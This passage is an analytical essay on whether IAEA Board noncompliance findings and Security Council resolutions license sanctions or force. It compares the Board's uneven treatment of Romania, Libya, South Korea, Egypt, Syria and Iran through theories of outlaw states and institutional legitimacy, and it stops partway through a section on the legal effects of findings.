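# IAEA noncompliance findings and Security Council resolutions as licences for coercion

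## What is a noncompliance finding, and how could it mark a state as an outlaw?

A noncompliance finding is a decision by the Board of Governors (the Board) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) that a state has broken its nuclear safeguards agreement. The IAEA promotes civilian nuclear technology and checks that states do not use it to make weapons. Under safeguards, states declare their nuclear material, the IAEA keeps accounts of it, and inspectors visit to check the accounts. The Board, which has 35 member states, votes on whether a state has failed in these duties. It can then report the failure to the United Nations Security Council, a step called referral.

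On 12 June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance, and Israel began bombing Iran the next day. Iranian officials said the vote had given Israel a pretext, while the Israeli government said it was acting against an imminent nuclear threat. The Board had not authorised an attack and had no power to do so. Still, the timing revived an old question about whether declaring a state in breach of its international obligations makes it easier for other states to punish or attack it. The question also matters for AI policy, because several proposals for controlling advanced AI would give an international body a similar power to declare violations.

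### The treaty, the Agency and the Council

Most safeguards agreements exist because of the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which came into force in 1970. The treaty counts the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France and China as nuclear-weapon states because they exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. They may keep their weapons but have agreed to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Every other member promises never to acquire nuclear weapons and accepts safeguards on all its nuclear material, and in return keeps the right to civilian nuclear energy. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving.

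The division largely determines who can face a finding. A member without nuclear weapons has a comprehensive safeguards agreement, which covers everything nuclear on its territory and can be broken in many ways. The five nuclear-weapon states let inspectors into only the civilian facilities they choose. Israel, which most analysts believe has nuclear weapons, has no comprehensive agreement.

Safeguards rely on accounting because peaceful and military nuclear programmes use much the same equipment. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can enrich it further for bombs, so inspectors can learn little about a state's intentions from the machines. They look instead for gaps, such as undeclared material, uranium particles at a site where the state reported no nuclear work, or questions it will not answer. A noncompliance finding rests on such gaps. It establishes that the state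 has broken an agreement about declarations and access, but does not establish that it has built a bomb or decided to build one.

The Board commands no troops and cannot order a trade embargo. Governments that want a binding decision of that kind must go to the Security Council. Five of its fifteen members are permanent and have a veto, and they are the same five states that may keep nuclear weapons under the NPT. Hurd (2014), in *The UN Security Council and the International Rule of Law*, traces the Council's powers through the UN Charter. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists. If it decides that one does, it can impose economic sanctions and other non-military measures under Article 41, or authorise military action under Article 42. These articles are in Chapter VII of the Charter, so diplomats call a resolution based on them "a Chapter VII resolution".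 Article 25 obliges every UN member to carry out the Council's decisions, which cannot be appealed.

The Charter forbids the UN to intervene in a state's domestic affairs, but as Hurd points out, a threat to international peace is by definition not a domestic affair, and the Council decides what counts as a threat. The drafters left the phrase undefined and expected practice to define it, so each new use widens the Council's reach. The Council extended it to the spread of nuclear weapons early, in January 1992, when its president, speaking for the members, declared the proliferation of weapons of mass destruction a threat to international peace and security.

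Hurd observes that when the Security Council identifies a threat to the peace, it makes a political judgment and does not thereby find that anyone has acted illegally. The IAEA Board can declare that a state has breached a legal agreement, but it has no means of coercion. A state may breach its safeguards agreement without endangering anyone, and the reverse is also possible. People easily confuse the two judgments in public argument, and the target then appears to be what international theory calls an outlaw, a lawbreaker whom others are entitled to punish.

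### Outlaw states in Simpson and Rawls

Gerry Simpson (2004), in *Great Powers and Outlaw States*, argues that the sovereign equality lawyers usually ascribe to states has coexisted since the early nineteenth century with two forms of legal inequality. He calls the first "legalised hegemony", meaning the privileges that lesser states concede to a few Great Powers. The Security Council veto is the plainest modern example. The second, "anti-pluralism", means drawing legal distinctions between states according to how they behave abroad or govern themselves at home. Nabati (2003), in *Gerry Simpson, Great Powers and Outlaw State*, a review of the book, explains that anti-pluralist practice denies some states, the outlaws, full participation in international legal life on the ground of a moral or political incapacity such as aggressive tendencies.

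The NPT has something of both. Five members hold a privilege in law, and the rest can lose standing by misbehaving under rules that do not bind the five in the same way. (One difference from Simpson's nineteenth-century cases is that the members without weapons signed up to this.)

Simpson uses "outlaw" to mean a state under close supervision, which is nearly the opposite of what the word suggests, someone whom society has cast out and left alone. His main example is Iraq in the 1990s, where Security Council sanctions were so harsh that he regards them as a kind of criminal penalty that compromised the country's sovereignty. *Great Powers and Outlaw States* (2008), a long review on the Pashukanis blog that borrows the book's title, quotes his comparison of the modern outlaw with a criminal under supervision, "subject to constant monitoring and occasionally arbitrary violence". A state under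 a noncompliance finding is certainly monitored more, with more inspectors, deadlines and reports than a state in good standing. In Iran's case, people dispute whether arbitrary violence follows too.

Twelve years after the book, Simpson (2016), in *The End of the End of History*, explained more specifically how a state arrives at this position. He took up a suggestion by Isobel Roele, another international lawyer, that the states which suffer intervention are distinguished more by being incorrigible than by being illiberal. In his view, the interventions in Serbia, Iraq and Libya had less to do with democracy or human rights than with impatience at governments that ignored successive Security Council resolutions. Before the invasion of Iraq, he notes, its supporters continually cited the "13 resolutions" that the Council had passed. He also agrees with Roele that Russia and China would more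 readily accept a resolution authorising intervention if its sponsors complained of defiance and did not invoke liberal values.

If that is right, an institution's demands can create the offence for which others later punish the state. This is how Libya first came under Council sanctions. In January 1992 the Council urged Libya to hand over the suspects in the bombing of Pan Am Flight 103. Libya did not, and two months later the Council ordered diplomatic and economic sanctions under Chapter VII, to begin in mid-April unless Libya complied. The original charge was terrorism, but disobedience triggered the sanctions, and disobedience is much easier to prove. The same can happen in safeguards disputes, because a government that did little wrong, or whose wrongdoing nobody can establish, may still refuse an inspection, and everyone can see the refusal.

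The Pashukanis reviewer makes the serious objection that Simpson's scheme requires the Great Powers to act in concert, which they seldom do. The reviewer thinks the apparent unity of 1991 owed a good deal to Soviet weakness, and adds that many Western liberals see Russia and China as halfway to outlaw status, which gives both states reason to distrust the category. The objection has gained force since 2008. Russia and China both voted against the June 2025 finding on Iran, so if Iran lost standing that day, it did not lose it in the judgment of all the Great Powers.

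John Rawls, the American political philosopher, used the term "outlaw state" for a different purpose. Rawls (1999), in *The Law of Peoples*, asks what principles just societies should follow towards one another and towards other societies, and sorts societies into five types: liberal peoples, "decent" peoples that are not liberal but respect human rights and consult their citizens, outlaw states, societies burdened by unfavourable conditions, and benevolent absolutisms. Outlaw states are regimes that refuse to comply with a reasonable set of principles for international conduct. Mandle and Reidy (2015), in *Outlaw states*, an entry in a lexicon of Rawls's terms, define them more narrowly as states that violate either the duty of non-intervention or human rights. Other societies then owe an outlaw state neither toleration nor respect as a member of international society, and some ordinary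 duties towards it lapse, including the duty to honour treaties. They may impose sanctions for human rights abuses and, if the abuses are grave enough, intervene by force. They may also go to war if they "sincerely and reasonably believe" that the outlaw state seriously endangers their safety.

Honouring treaties is among Rawls's principles, so a regime that persistently breaches its safeguards agreement might count as an outlaw under his broad definition. Under the narrower reading it would not, unless it also attacked its neighbours or abused its people. Other states may not attack even a confirmed outlaw at will, because war still requires a reasonable belief in serious danger. A noncompliance finding could support such a belief, weakly if the breach concerned old paperwork and more strongly if it concerned missing bomb-grade uranium. Rawls gives little help with the details and lists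 nuclear weapons among the problems that his book will treat briefly or leave aside.

Rawls and Simpson would therefore treat a finding differently. Because Rawls offers a justification, he would ask whether the finding is true and whether the danger is real. Simpson's account is descriptive, and, as Nabati notes, he expressly declines to ask whether some states ought to be treated as outlaws. On his account, a finding helps make a state an outlaw whether or not the finding is accurate. Iraq in 2003 shows how widely the two approaches can diverge. Twelve years of Council demands had marked it as a defiant state, but the weapons stockpiles its accusers feared did not exist.

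Rawls's theory also provides no court to decide who is an outlaw. Liberal and decent peoples judge for themselves, so the category expands. Six years after *The Law of Peoples* was published, *Just War against an “Outlaw” Region* (2005), a chapter on the war against Saddam Hussein, extended the idea from a single state to the whole Middle East. An international body that votes on specific breaches of specific agreements would at least limit how broadly the label is applied. Even someone who worries about how governments use findings therefore has one reason to want them.

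### Why an institution's approval might matter

The political scientist Inis Claude gave the classic account of what the UN does in such cases in *Collective Legitimization as a Political Function of the United Nations* (1966). He argued that the organisation had come to dispense "politically significant approval and disapproval" of what states claim and do. Governments want the approval and fear the disapproval, apart from any enforcement that comes with it.

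A noncompliance finding expresses only disapproval. When the IAEA Board finds Iran in noncompliance, it disapproves of Iran's conduct without approving of Israel's. The finding makes an attack more acceptable to an audience only if that audience reasons that attacking a state is less wrong when the state has itself done wrong. People often reason this way about burglars and bullies, but it is not obvious that governments do so about each other. Much of the argument over findings depends on whether they do.

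Hurd explains the Council's influence by its legitimacy, which he defines as an actor's belief that an institution has a right to be obeyed. This belief doesn't depend on whether the institution is just, and it can vary between audiences. In his account, states also use international law as a resource, presenting what they want to do as compliance and what their opponents do as violation. A finding by an expert agency is valuable for that kind of argument because it lets a government say that the world's nuclear inspectorate has judged the target, which sounds better than saying that a rival has.

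Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability*, observes that since the 1991 Gulf War governments have behaved as if failing to win Council approval would harm them. He argues that this would be puzzling if approval drew its force from law or morality. In his account, governments and citizens want political reassurance about the consequences of a proposed war, rather than an independent ruling on whether it is appropriate. If the Council approves, they learn that the other major powers will tolerate the operation. If it refuses, they learn that the operation crosses a limit worth defending and that they can expect others to resist it too. The decision is a focal point, a signal on which many states can coordinate because each knows that the rest have seen it. Voeten is mainly concerned with American power, which this coordination helps other states to limit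 while still cooperating with Washington.

If Hurd is right, an IAEA noncompliance finding carries weight because audiences trust the Agency, and it could do so even when the great powers disagree about it. If Voeten is right, the Agency's technical verdict should matter rather little by itself, because knowing that a state hid some uranium doesn't help anyone predict how a war would go or who would oppose it. It would matter more which governments voted for the finding and whether they also backed the use of force.

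In *The Legitimacy of the UN Security Council*, Binder and Heupel (2015) tried to measure how much legitimacy the Council has to confer. They collected the evaluative statements that states made about the Council in General Assembly debates on its annual reports between 1991 and 2009. Negative statements far outnumbered positive ones. States complained most about the Council's procedures, next about its performance, and hardly at all about whether it kept to its legal mandate. Democracies, members of the OECD (a club of mostly rich countries) and states with a seat on the Council were less critical than the rest. Binder and Heupel use these findings to challenge Claude and Hurd, asking why anyone would seek approval from a body held in such low regard. Their data also cast doubt on Voeten's theory, since states did not seem to think that the Council restrains its powerful members, although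 Binder and Heupel acknowledge that they did not test the theory directly.

The measure probably overstates the discontent. A yearly debate on the Council's report encourages complaints, especially from states without a seat, and what delegates say there may not reliably predict what their governments do in a crisis. The differences between groups of states seem more useful. Approval that impresses Western democracies may have little effect on opinion in much of the rest of the world.

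### Legal licence, political licence and three rival views

"Licence" can have a legal or a political meaning here. A legal licence is an authorisation that makes an otherwise unlawful coercive act lawful. In November 1990, after Iraq had invaded Kuwait, the Security Council authorised states to use "all necessary means" to drive it out, which gave a secure justification for a war that might otherwise have needed a different one. A political licence is a reduction in the opposition or burdens that a coercing state faces, whether or not its act is lawful. It may take the form of milder criticism, open airspace, allies who contribute forces, buyers who agree to stop purchasing the target's oil, or voters who tolerate the war.

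A legal licence and a political licence can each exist without the other. NATO bombed Yugoslavia in March 1999 without the Council's authorisation, and most international lawyers thought it lacked a legal licence. Two days into the bombing, Russia asked the Council to condemn it. Twelve of the fifteen members voted no, including seven states outside NATO, which gave the bombing a sizeable political licence. A Board finding does not authorise force, so if it licenses an attack at all, the licence is probably political.

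There are three competing views of what findings do. The first is that findings license coercion, because governments and publics that had held back become more willing to accept sanctions or force once the Board or the Council has declared a breach. This view predicts that willingness will visibly increase after the vote, and that a state planning to use force will try to obtain a finding first.

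On the second view, governments decide on coercion for their own reasons and cite whatever finding is available as a pretext. The best evidence for this is that states have used force without any finding. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, when the Board had made no finding against Iraq, and a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, almost four years before the Board found Syria in noncompliance. The Security Council unanimously condemned the 1981 attack, while the 2007 attack drew little protest from anyone but Syria and a few of its friends. Neither attack had a finding behind it, so something else must explain the different reactions. But governments would not bother to cite findings if doing so won nobody over, so the pretext view in its pure form holds only if they cite them out of habit or for show. A more defensible version is that findings make other states more willing to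 accept an attack without affecting whether it happens, which concedes part of the first view.

The third view is that findings restrain coercion by channelling it into inspections and sanctions. A government alarmed by a neighbour's nuclear programme can demand access, set a deadline and press for an embargo, and each step gives it an alternative to bombing. Referral also moves the dispute to the Council, where a veto can block a resolution authorising war, and on Voeten's theory other states treat the lack of Council approval as a sign of a limit they should defend. The restraint may not last, though. Every inspection the target refuses and every resolution it ignores adds to a record of defiance that, according to Simpson, wears out the patience of powerful states. A finding that delays a war for a decade could later be used to justify one.

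## How does the IAEA Board find noncompliance, and does it treat like cases alike?

Governments on the IAEA Board vote on whether a state is in noncompliance, using evidence supplied by inspectors. No treaty or rule exactly defines noncompliance, and the Board has spared some states for conduct that closely resembled what it condemned in others. Governments that cite a finding to justify sanctions or force usually present it as the verdict of neutral inspectors, but the way the Board reaches findings and its uneven treatment of states limit how far a finding can persuade anyone who does not already agree with it.

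### From inspection to referral

The procedure rests on a single paragraph of the IAEA Statute, the Agency's founding treaty, which entered into force in 1957 and which the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reprints. Under Article XII.C, inspectors "shall report any non-compliance to the Director General", who heads the Agency's staff, the Secretariat. The Director General passes the report to the Board, and the Board calls on the state "to remedy forthwith any non-compliance which it finds to have occurred". The Board also "shall report the non-compliance" to all IAEA members, the Security Council and the UN General Assembly. Goldschmidt (2009), in *Exposing Nuclear Non-compliance*, counts five steps: the inspectors report, the Director General transmits, and the Board makes a finding, demands a remedy and reports to the Council. The Board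 can take its three steps together or one at a time. (Goldschmidt had earlier headed the Agency's safeguards department.)

Findlay (2015), in *Proliferation Alert!*, calls it naive to expect, as the drafters seem to have done, that everything would follow automatically once an inspector raised the alarm. Inspectors first take up a problem with the plant operator or the state's nuclear authority. If that fails, the safeguards department writes to the government to ask for explanations or further access. It also weighs satellite images and intelligence from member states, and the department's head decides whether the case is credible enough to take to the Director General. Even the technical thresholds are open to argument. In North Korea's case, the inspectors' first figures differed from the declared ones by 60 grams, less than the 100 grams that technically counts as a discrepancy, and staff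 debated at length before they told the Director General.

The Director General can then summon the state's ambassador or visit its capital to try to settle the matter before the Board hears of it, although Article XII.C does not mention this option. Findlay sees good reasons for this, since the breach may be innocent and the Agency may be mistaken. But it also means that outsiders cannot tell how many breaches are settled quietly, or which states were involved. The Agency summarises problems in an annual Safeguards Implementation Report but does not publish the full text.

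When a case reaches the Board, its members hear technical briefings, question the experts and usually ask for more reports. They prefer consensus and vote only when they cannot reach it. Under Article VI of the Statute, a simple majority of those present and voting decides, and abstentions do not count as votes. Two-thirds of the members make a quorum. The Board found Syria in noncompliance in 2011 by 17 votes to 6, with 11 abstentions, so fewer than half of its 35 members supported the finding. Findlay charted the votes on Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria between 1991 and 2011 and found that support fell each time. The June 2025 finding on Iran received slightly more support than the Syria finding, with 19 votes in favour, 3 against and 11 abstentions, according to MyJoyOnline, a Ghanaian news site.

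The Statute also determines who sits on the Board. Each year the outgoing Board picks the states most advanced in nuclear technology to fill 13 seats. The full membership elects the other 22 members by region for two-year terms. The permanent members of the Security Council also sit on the Board, but they have no veto there. The Board can therefore adopt a finding over the objections of Russia and China, as it did in June 2025, whereas either state could veto a sanctions resolution in the Council.

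Diplomats call the last step "referral", though the Statute uses only the word "report". According to Findlay, the Agency's lawyers dislike "referral" because it implies that the Board hands the case over, when inspectors keep working on it and the Board keeps discussing it. The Board also has penalties of its own. It can cut off technical assistance, ask for the return of equipment, or recommend that the membership suspend the state by a two-thirds vote. It has tended to report to the Council instead, for fear that these penalties would lead the state to leave the Agency and the NPT.

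Article III.B.4 of the Statute gives the Agency another route to the Security Council. If the Agency's work raises "questions that are within the competence of the Security Council", it "shall notify" the Council as the body mainly responsible for international peace and security. No breach is necessary, and Findlay suggests that the provision could serve where suspicion is strong but the evidence is incomplete. In June 2025 the Board found Iran in noncompliance under Article XII.C, and separately found that the Director General's inability to vouch for the peaceful nature of Iran's nuclear programme raised questions for the Council under Article III.B.4 (UK government 2025). The second finding suggested a threat to the peace but did not declare one.

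Once the Board has found a state in noncompliance, the question is mostly when it must report the state to the Security Council. A commentary on New Paradigms Forum stresses that the Statute's phrase "shall report" is mandatory. Goldschmidt agrees but points out that the Statute sets no deadline. The Board found Iran in noncompliance in September 2005 and reported it the following February. After the June 2025 finding, it waited until September 2026, when 23 members voted to send the matter to the Council, with Russia, China and Niger against and 8 abstaining (Al-Monitor, 2026). The Express Tribune's *IAEA reports Iran to UN Security Council* explains that this took a separate resolution. Governments can therefore win a finding first and bargain over the referral afterwards.

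### A standard that nobody has defined

Most of the states that the Board judges have agreements based on the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), which specialists call by its document number, INFCIRC/153. The document does not contain the word "noncompliance". Its paragraph 19 applies when the Board concludes that the Agency "is not able to verify that there has been no diversion" of material to weapons. The Board then "may make the reports provided for in paragraph C of Article XII" of the Statute. Before reporting, it must consider how much assurance safeguards have provided and give the state "every reasonable opportunity" to supply more.

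When the Board finds a state in noncompliance, it asserts that the state has broken its agreement, whereas a finding that the Agency is "not able to verify" concerns only the limits of what the Agency knows. A state that fails to declare a few grams of uranium but later accounts for all of it has broken its agreement, even though verification has succeeded. If a fire destroys a state's records, inspectors may be unable to confirm that nothing is missing, even though the state has done nothing wrong. In June 2025 the Board made both findings about Iran. A politician who wants to frighten an audience can easily misrepresent "we cannot rule out diversion" as "the inspectors found a weapons programme".

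People also disagree about what "not able to verify" means. In the Arms Control Association's *Staying Credible*, Peter Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, distinguishes a narrow reading, in which verification has failed because the state withheld cooperation, from a broad one, in which inspectors lack sufficient grounds to state that no diversion has taken place. Jenkins thinks the narrow reading would miss too much, because only three of the five states the Board had by then reported to the Security Council had withheld cooperation.

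Carlson (2022), in *IAEA safeguards*, draws on a history of the early 1970s negotiations that American participants compiled. On this account, the negotiators doubted that the Agency would ever catch a state in the act of diversion, so they wrote paragraph 19 to let the Board act on strong suspicion. Carlson therefore reads "may" as letting the Board make a finding without proof, but not as letting it withhold a finding from the Council. Findlay reads the same language as a deliberate step away from the Statute's automatic procedure. The difference between the two readings matters less because the Board can always avoid the duty to report by declining to make the finding.

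Carlson nonetheless requires a minimum of evidence. International fact-finders normally ask what is more likely than not, so in his view the Board cannot infer that a state diverted material just because it does not know what the material was for. If the state offers a reasonable explanation, the Agency has to investigate it. He treats outright obstruction differently. A state that refuses a special inspection has frustrated the whole agreement, and the Board need not decide what the state was hiding.

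A state that thinks a Board finding is wrong has little recourse. Under the IAEA's model safeguards agreement, most disputes about an agreement go to three arbitrators, whose ruling binds both sides. Paragraph 22 excludes disputes over a finding under paragraph 19, which leaves the final decision with the governments that made the finding.

No one with authority has defined noncompliance. *Compliance Conundrums and the Credibility of the IAEA* (Alvira, 2026) quotes the Agency's 2022 glossary, which describes it as "a violation by a State of its obligations under its safeguards agreement". The glossary has no legal status, and its definition is broad enough to cover a form submitted late. Carlson defines noncompliance much more narrowly, as a material breach, which is the violation of a provision essential to an agreement's purpose. He argues that only something serious would justify involving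 the Security Council.

The Board itself has proceeded case by case. Jenkins looked for what its first five findings, on Iraq, Romania, North Korea, Libya and Iran, had in common:

- The state had carried out undeclared activities connected with the production of fissile material, the uranium or plutonium that can fuel a bomb.
- It had kept material out of safeguards, or had diverted it.
- There was evidence that it had pursued a policy of concealment.
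- There was evidence that it had acted deliberately.
- Inspectors had at least grounds to suspect that it wanted the capacity to produce nuclear weapons.

Board members never insisted on proof of any of this, or on evidence that the state had decided to build a weapon. In Jenkins's view, they asked whether the case mattered enough to peace and security for the Council to know about it.

### Five decisions compared

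Most of the argument about findings concerns Iraq, North Korea and Iran, which later sections cover in detail. The five cases below are less famous, but they show more clearly what the Board has and has not treated as noncompliance.

| Case | What the state hid | Who disclosed it | The Board's decision and words | Referral | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Romania, 1992 | Laboratory separation of a very small quantity of plutonium in 1985, under the dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu | The government that came to power after him | Noncompliance, after an oral report by the Director General | Yes, for information | No penalty |
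| Libya, 2004 | Work on a nuclear-weapons programme over many years | Libya, when it renounced the programme in December 2003 | "Non-compliance", with a passage "commending" Libya for its corrective steps | Yes, "for information purposes only" | The Council's president welcomed Libya's cooperation, and the United States eased sanctions |
| South Korea, 2004 | Experiments in uranium enrichment and plutonium separation | South Korea, while preparing a fuller declaration to the IAEA | No finding. The failure to report was "of serious concern" | No | The IAEA later concluded that all the country's nuclear material was in peaceful use |
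| Egypt, 2005 | Uranium, thorium, irradiation experiments and design information for nuclear facilities | IAEA staff, who noticed published documents | No finding. The Director General had called the failures "a matter of concern" | No | The IAEA's annual reports stopped mentioning the case |
| Syria, 2011 | A reactor at Dair Alzour, which Israel had bombed in 2007 | The United States, which published intelligence about it in 2008 | Noncompliance, for building the reactor without declaring it | Yes, without the "information" limit | The Council took no action |

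South Korea reported itself in 2004, while preparing its first declaration under the Additional Protocol, a supplementary agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access. It told the Agency that scientists at a state research institute had enriched uranium by laser and handled plutonium without declaring either. The government insisted that it had neither known of the experiments nor authorised them, and began a diplomatic campaign to make that case. The Board noted that the quantities were not significant, that the experiments seemed to have stopped and that Seoul had cooperated. The chairman summed up the discussion, and the Board passed no resolution.

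Goldschmidt thinks this was clearly a case of noncompliance, because the work had gone on for years and some of Seoul's first responses to inspectors could be seen as attempts at concealment. He attributes the Board's decision not to make a finding partly to politics. The Board had not yet made a finding against Iran, whose violations were far more serious, and it would have been awkward to report South Korea first. Referral would also have embarrassed Seoul in the Six-Party Talks, the negotiations over North Korea's nuclear weapons. Jenkins defends the decision on the grounds that later events showed the experiments posed no danger to peace, but he concedes that a formal finding would have been better for the safeguards system because it would have set a low threshold for finding noncompliance in future cases.

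The leniency towards Egypt is harder to explain, because Egypt did not come forward. Agency staff noticed published documents that pointed to unreported work, and investigators found 67 kilograms of imported uranium tetrafluoride, 9.5 kilograms of thorium compounds and some fuel rods containing uranium enriched to 10 per cent. According to Goldschmidt, the Board probably reasoned that much of the work was old, that Egyptian scientists had published some of it, and that Egypt did not belong in the same category as Iran. The South Korean precedent, only months old, probably also helped.

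Goldschmidt answers each of these excuses. Publishing an experiment does not amount to declaring it to inspectors, because otherwise a state could shield a secret programme by publishing its results. Some of the irradiation experiments were recent, having taken place between 1990 and 2003. The quantities were small, but so was the 1.6 kilograms of uranium hexafluoride that Iran used to test centrifuges in secret, and the Board did not treat that as trivial. Goldschmidt accepts one important difference, which is that neither Egypt nor South Korea showed signs of military involvement or of a systematic effort to evade safeguards. Carlson attributes both cases largely to poor training, weak regulators and misunderstanding. Under his standard of material breach, the Board could reasonably decide that diversion was not the likely explanation.

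Libya had done much worse than South Korea or Egypt, since it admitted to pursuing nuclear weapons. The Board found it in noncompliance but told the Director General to report the matter "for information purposes only". By then Libya had given up the programme and was letting inspectors go beyond what its agreements required, so the Security Council had nothing left to compel. Libya later regained diplomatic relations with the United States, and in January 2008 it took a seat on the Council. Goldschmidt takes this as proof that a finding need not bring punishment. The Libyan case also weakens the argument for sparing South Korea and Egypt a finding, because only months before the South Korean decision the Board had named a breach and praised the state's conduct in the same resolution.

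Syria's actions after the bombing greatly affected how it was treated. Goldschmidt describes how it levelled and landscaped the site and removed large containers soon after the Agency asked for access, and refused to let inspectors visit other locations. In November 2008 he wanted the Board to give Syria 30 days to cooperate and then order a special inspection. The Board did not find Syria in noncompliance until June 2011, and the Security Council then took no action, so even a full referral does not guarantee coercion.

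### Alignment with Washington, or cooperation with inspectors?

Iranian officials have long complained of double standards. Goldschmidt, who had no sympathy for their position, noted in 2009 that Tehran was exploiting the Board's inconsistency over Libya, South Korea and Egypt. The complaint has some basis, since the outcome of nearly every case could have been predicted from the state's relations with Washington alone. The Board reported Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Syria to the Council as problems for it to deal with, and all four were adversaries of the United States. It made no finding against South Korea, an American ally, or Egypt, which receives a great deal of American military aid. It found Romania and Libya, which had recently turned towards the West, noncompliant but imposed no penalty.

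How each state treated the inspectors predicts the Board's decisions about as well as its relations with the United States do. The four adversaries had obstructed inspections or concealed their activities, and the other four had largely cooperated once the matter came out. With only eight cases and the two explanations so closely aligned, the outcomes cannot show which one accounts for the decisions. A fair test would need an American ally that kept inspectors out, or an adversary that confessed and remained an adversary.

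One episode comes close to the second. In November 2003 the Director General sent the Board a damning report on Iran, but Iran had just promised Britain, France and Germany that it would suspend uranium enrichment and accept wider inspections. The Board held off on a finding, and Jenkins recalls that almost all its members were content to do so. Although Iran was at odds with Washington, its promises protected it from a finding for nearly two years. Cooperation, or at least the prospect of it, seems to have influenced the Board even though Iran's alignment worked against it.

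Neither explanation easily accounts for the difference between Romania and South Korea. Both had separated plutonium in a laboratory, and both reported themselves while on good terms with the United States, yet the Board found only Romania in noncompliance. The most likely reason is that the finding did Romania no harm, since its new leaders were exposing the misdeeds of a dictator whom Romanians had overthrown. By 2004, with Iran's case before the Board, a finding had become an accusation that governments fought to avoid. If so, the Board had begun to consider the consequences of a noncompliance finding when deciding whether a state had failed to comply.

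Defenders of the Board can point out that paragraph 19 requires it to take a state's reassurances into account. Safeguards exist to give other countries confidence that material remains in peaceful use, and a state can restore some of that confidence by opening its laboratories but destroys it by bulldozing a site. Leniency also gives governments a reason to confess. These are good grounds for treating South Korea more gently than Syria, and they apply whether or not a state is a friend of the United States.

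But these mitigating circumstances are better grounds for a light penalty than for withholding a finding. A court can convict someone and take a confession into account in the sentence. The Board did roughly this with Libya, but with South Korea and Egypt it treated the mitigating circumstances as reasons not to find an offence. Whatever one thinks of Iran's programme, an Iranian diplomat can therefore make the narrow but correct point that the Board declared Iran a violator for acts that it called only a concern elsewhere.

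Other complaints about unequal treatment concern the treaties more than the Board. The five recognised nuclear-weapon states have no comprehensive agreements. India, Israel and Pakistan have older agreements that cover particular items. Findlay points out that under these the Agency "may" take the Statute's measures in response to a breach. Syria broke its promises when it built an undeclared reactor, but Israel could build the same reactor without any breach because it never promised to declare it.

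This is legally consistent, because Syria had accepted the obligation and Israel had not. But it means that findings are a limited measure of danger. They identify states that have broken nuclear promises, so the states that made the fewest promises run the least risk of a finding, however many weapons they own. This would be true even if the Board were perfectly impartial. Governments that resent Israel's position have little reason to accept an IAEA finding as a guide to which states threaten the peace.

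### Rules or discretion?

Goldschmidt wants to remove most of the Board's discretion in classifying cases. Under his proposal, any special report from the Director General to the Board on one state's safeguards would be treated as a report of noncompliance unless it stated otherwise. This would end arguments about wording. In the Iranian and Libyan cases, the Director General wrote of a "breach of its obligation to comply". Goldschmidt considers this the same as noncompliance, but Iran then claimed that inspectors had never found any noncompliance. He would also have the Board retroactively declare South Korea and Egypt to have been in noncompliance, commend their cooperation and report both to the Security Council for information only.

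The danger is that officials would stop writing special reports about friendly or merely careless states and leave their breaches to the confidential annual report. Goldschmidt considers this unlikely, because the Secretariat could not risk covering up what might later prove to be a weapons programme. He would also have the annual report name the states that cause difficulties, and he says that being named has often improved states' behaviour.

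Carlson recommends a more modest step, that the Agency and its members agree on what "diversion" and "noncompliance" mean, possibly through the glossary. The glossary's 2022 wording does not provide that shared understanding. Taken literally, it would put South Korea and Egypt in noncompliance, along with every state that has ever filed a faulty report. It is also not binding, so the Board can ignore it.

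The International Commission on Nuclear Non-proliferation and Disarmament, an expert panel that reported in 2009, proposed instead that the IAEA confine itself essentially to technical criteria and leave the political consequences to the Security Council. It also complained that the Agency had demanded more evidence than its own agreements required. Jenkins, who wrote his article partly to answer the panel, doubts that handing the decision to technical officials would take the politics out of it. He recalls that Director General Mohamed ElBaradei openly tried to prevent a finding against Iran in the weeks before the September 2005 vote. Jenkins believes there would have been no finding if the decision had been ElBaradei's alone.

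Jenkins also fears that reluctant governments could use a precise definition as an excuse. A majority could decline to report a dangerous case that fell outside the wording, and no drafting committee could foresee every kind of violation. Discretion leaves time for diplomacy and lets the Board give a state the benefit of the doubt. He wants members to treat past decisions somewhat like case law. The weakness of this idea, which he partly admits, is that the Board does not explain why it makes a finding or declines to. Lawyers can follow a precedent because the court has given its reasons, but in the South Korean case governments have only a chairman's summary.

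Findlay also opposes automatic rules. He doubts that careful definitions would settle the marginal cases, where conduct is suspicious but not damning, and he approves of the Secretariat's 2003 decision that it need not use the word "noncompliance" in its reports. He thinks the inspectors should set out the evidence as accurately as they can, and the Board should take responsibility for the accusation. He recommends more openness, starting with publication of the annual report. That would let outsiders see which states had received only a private warning, and test the charge of favouritism against more than eight cases.

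The choice affects how useful a finding is to a government that wants to coerce another. Findings are now rare, so each one looks like a grave condemnation. If the Board adopted Goldschmidt's rule, allies and careless states would receive findings too, many of them for information only. The word "noncompliance" would then no longer be enough of an accusation by itself, and a government would have to show that the target had sought weapons or defied inspectors.

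## What do a finding and a Security Council resolution permit in law?

A noncompliance finding allows the IAEA to withdraw its help from the offender and moves the dispute towards the Security Council, but it does not permit any state to use force. Only the Council can order sanctions that bind every UN member or authorise a war. A government that wants to attack without the Council's authority has to claim self-defence, and the finding can then serve only as evidence for that claim.

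### What the Board can do and what referral adds

The IAEA Statute lets the Board cut nuclear assistance, including assistance from another member, or ask for equipment back only if the state has failed to correct the breach "within a reasonable time". A state can lose its membership rights only if it has "persistently violated" its obligations, and the General Conference, the yearly meeting of all IAEA members, makes that decision. The IAEA's *Record of the Three Hundred and Thirty-Second Plenary Meeting* (1990) shows African delegates still pressing the Conference to act on an earlier Board recommendation to suspend South Africa. These penalties hurt states that need foreign nuclear help, but a state that builds its own centrifuges can largely ignore them.

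A finding may also help other states justify penalties short of force. Any government may end aid or trade it never promised to provide, with or without a finding. If it wants to withhold something it does owe, such as performance of a trade treaty, it can try to justify this as a countermeasure, meaning a response to another state's earlier breach. Lawyers disagree about whether states not directly injured by the breach may take countermeasures. But the UN International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility prohibit countermeasures that involve the threat or use of force.

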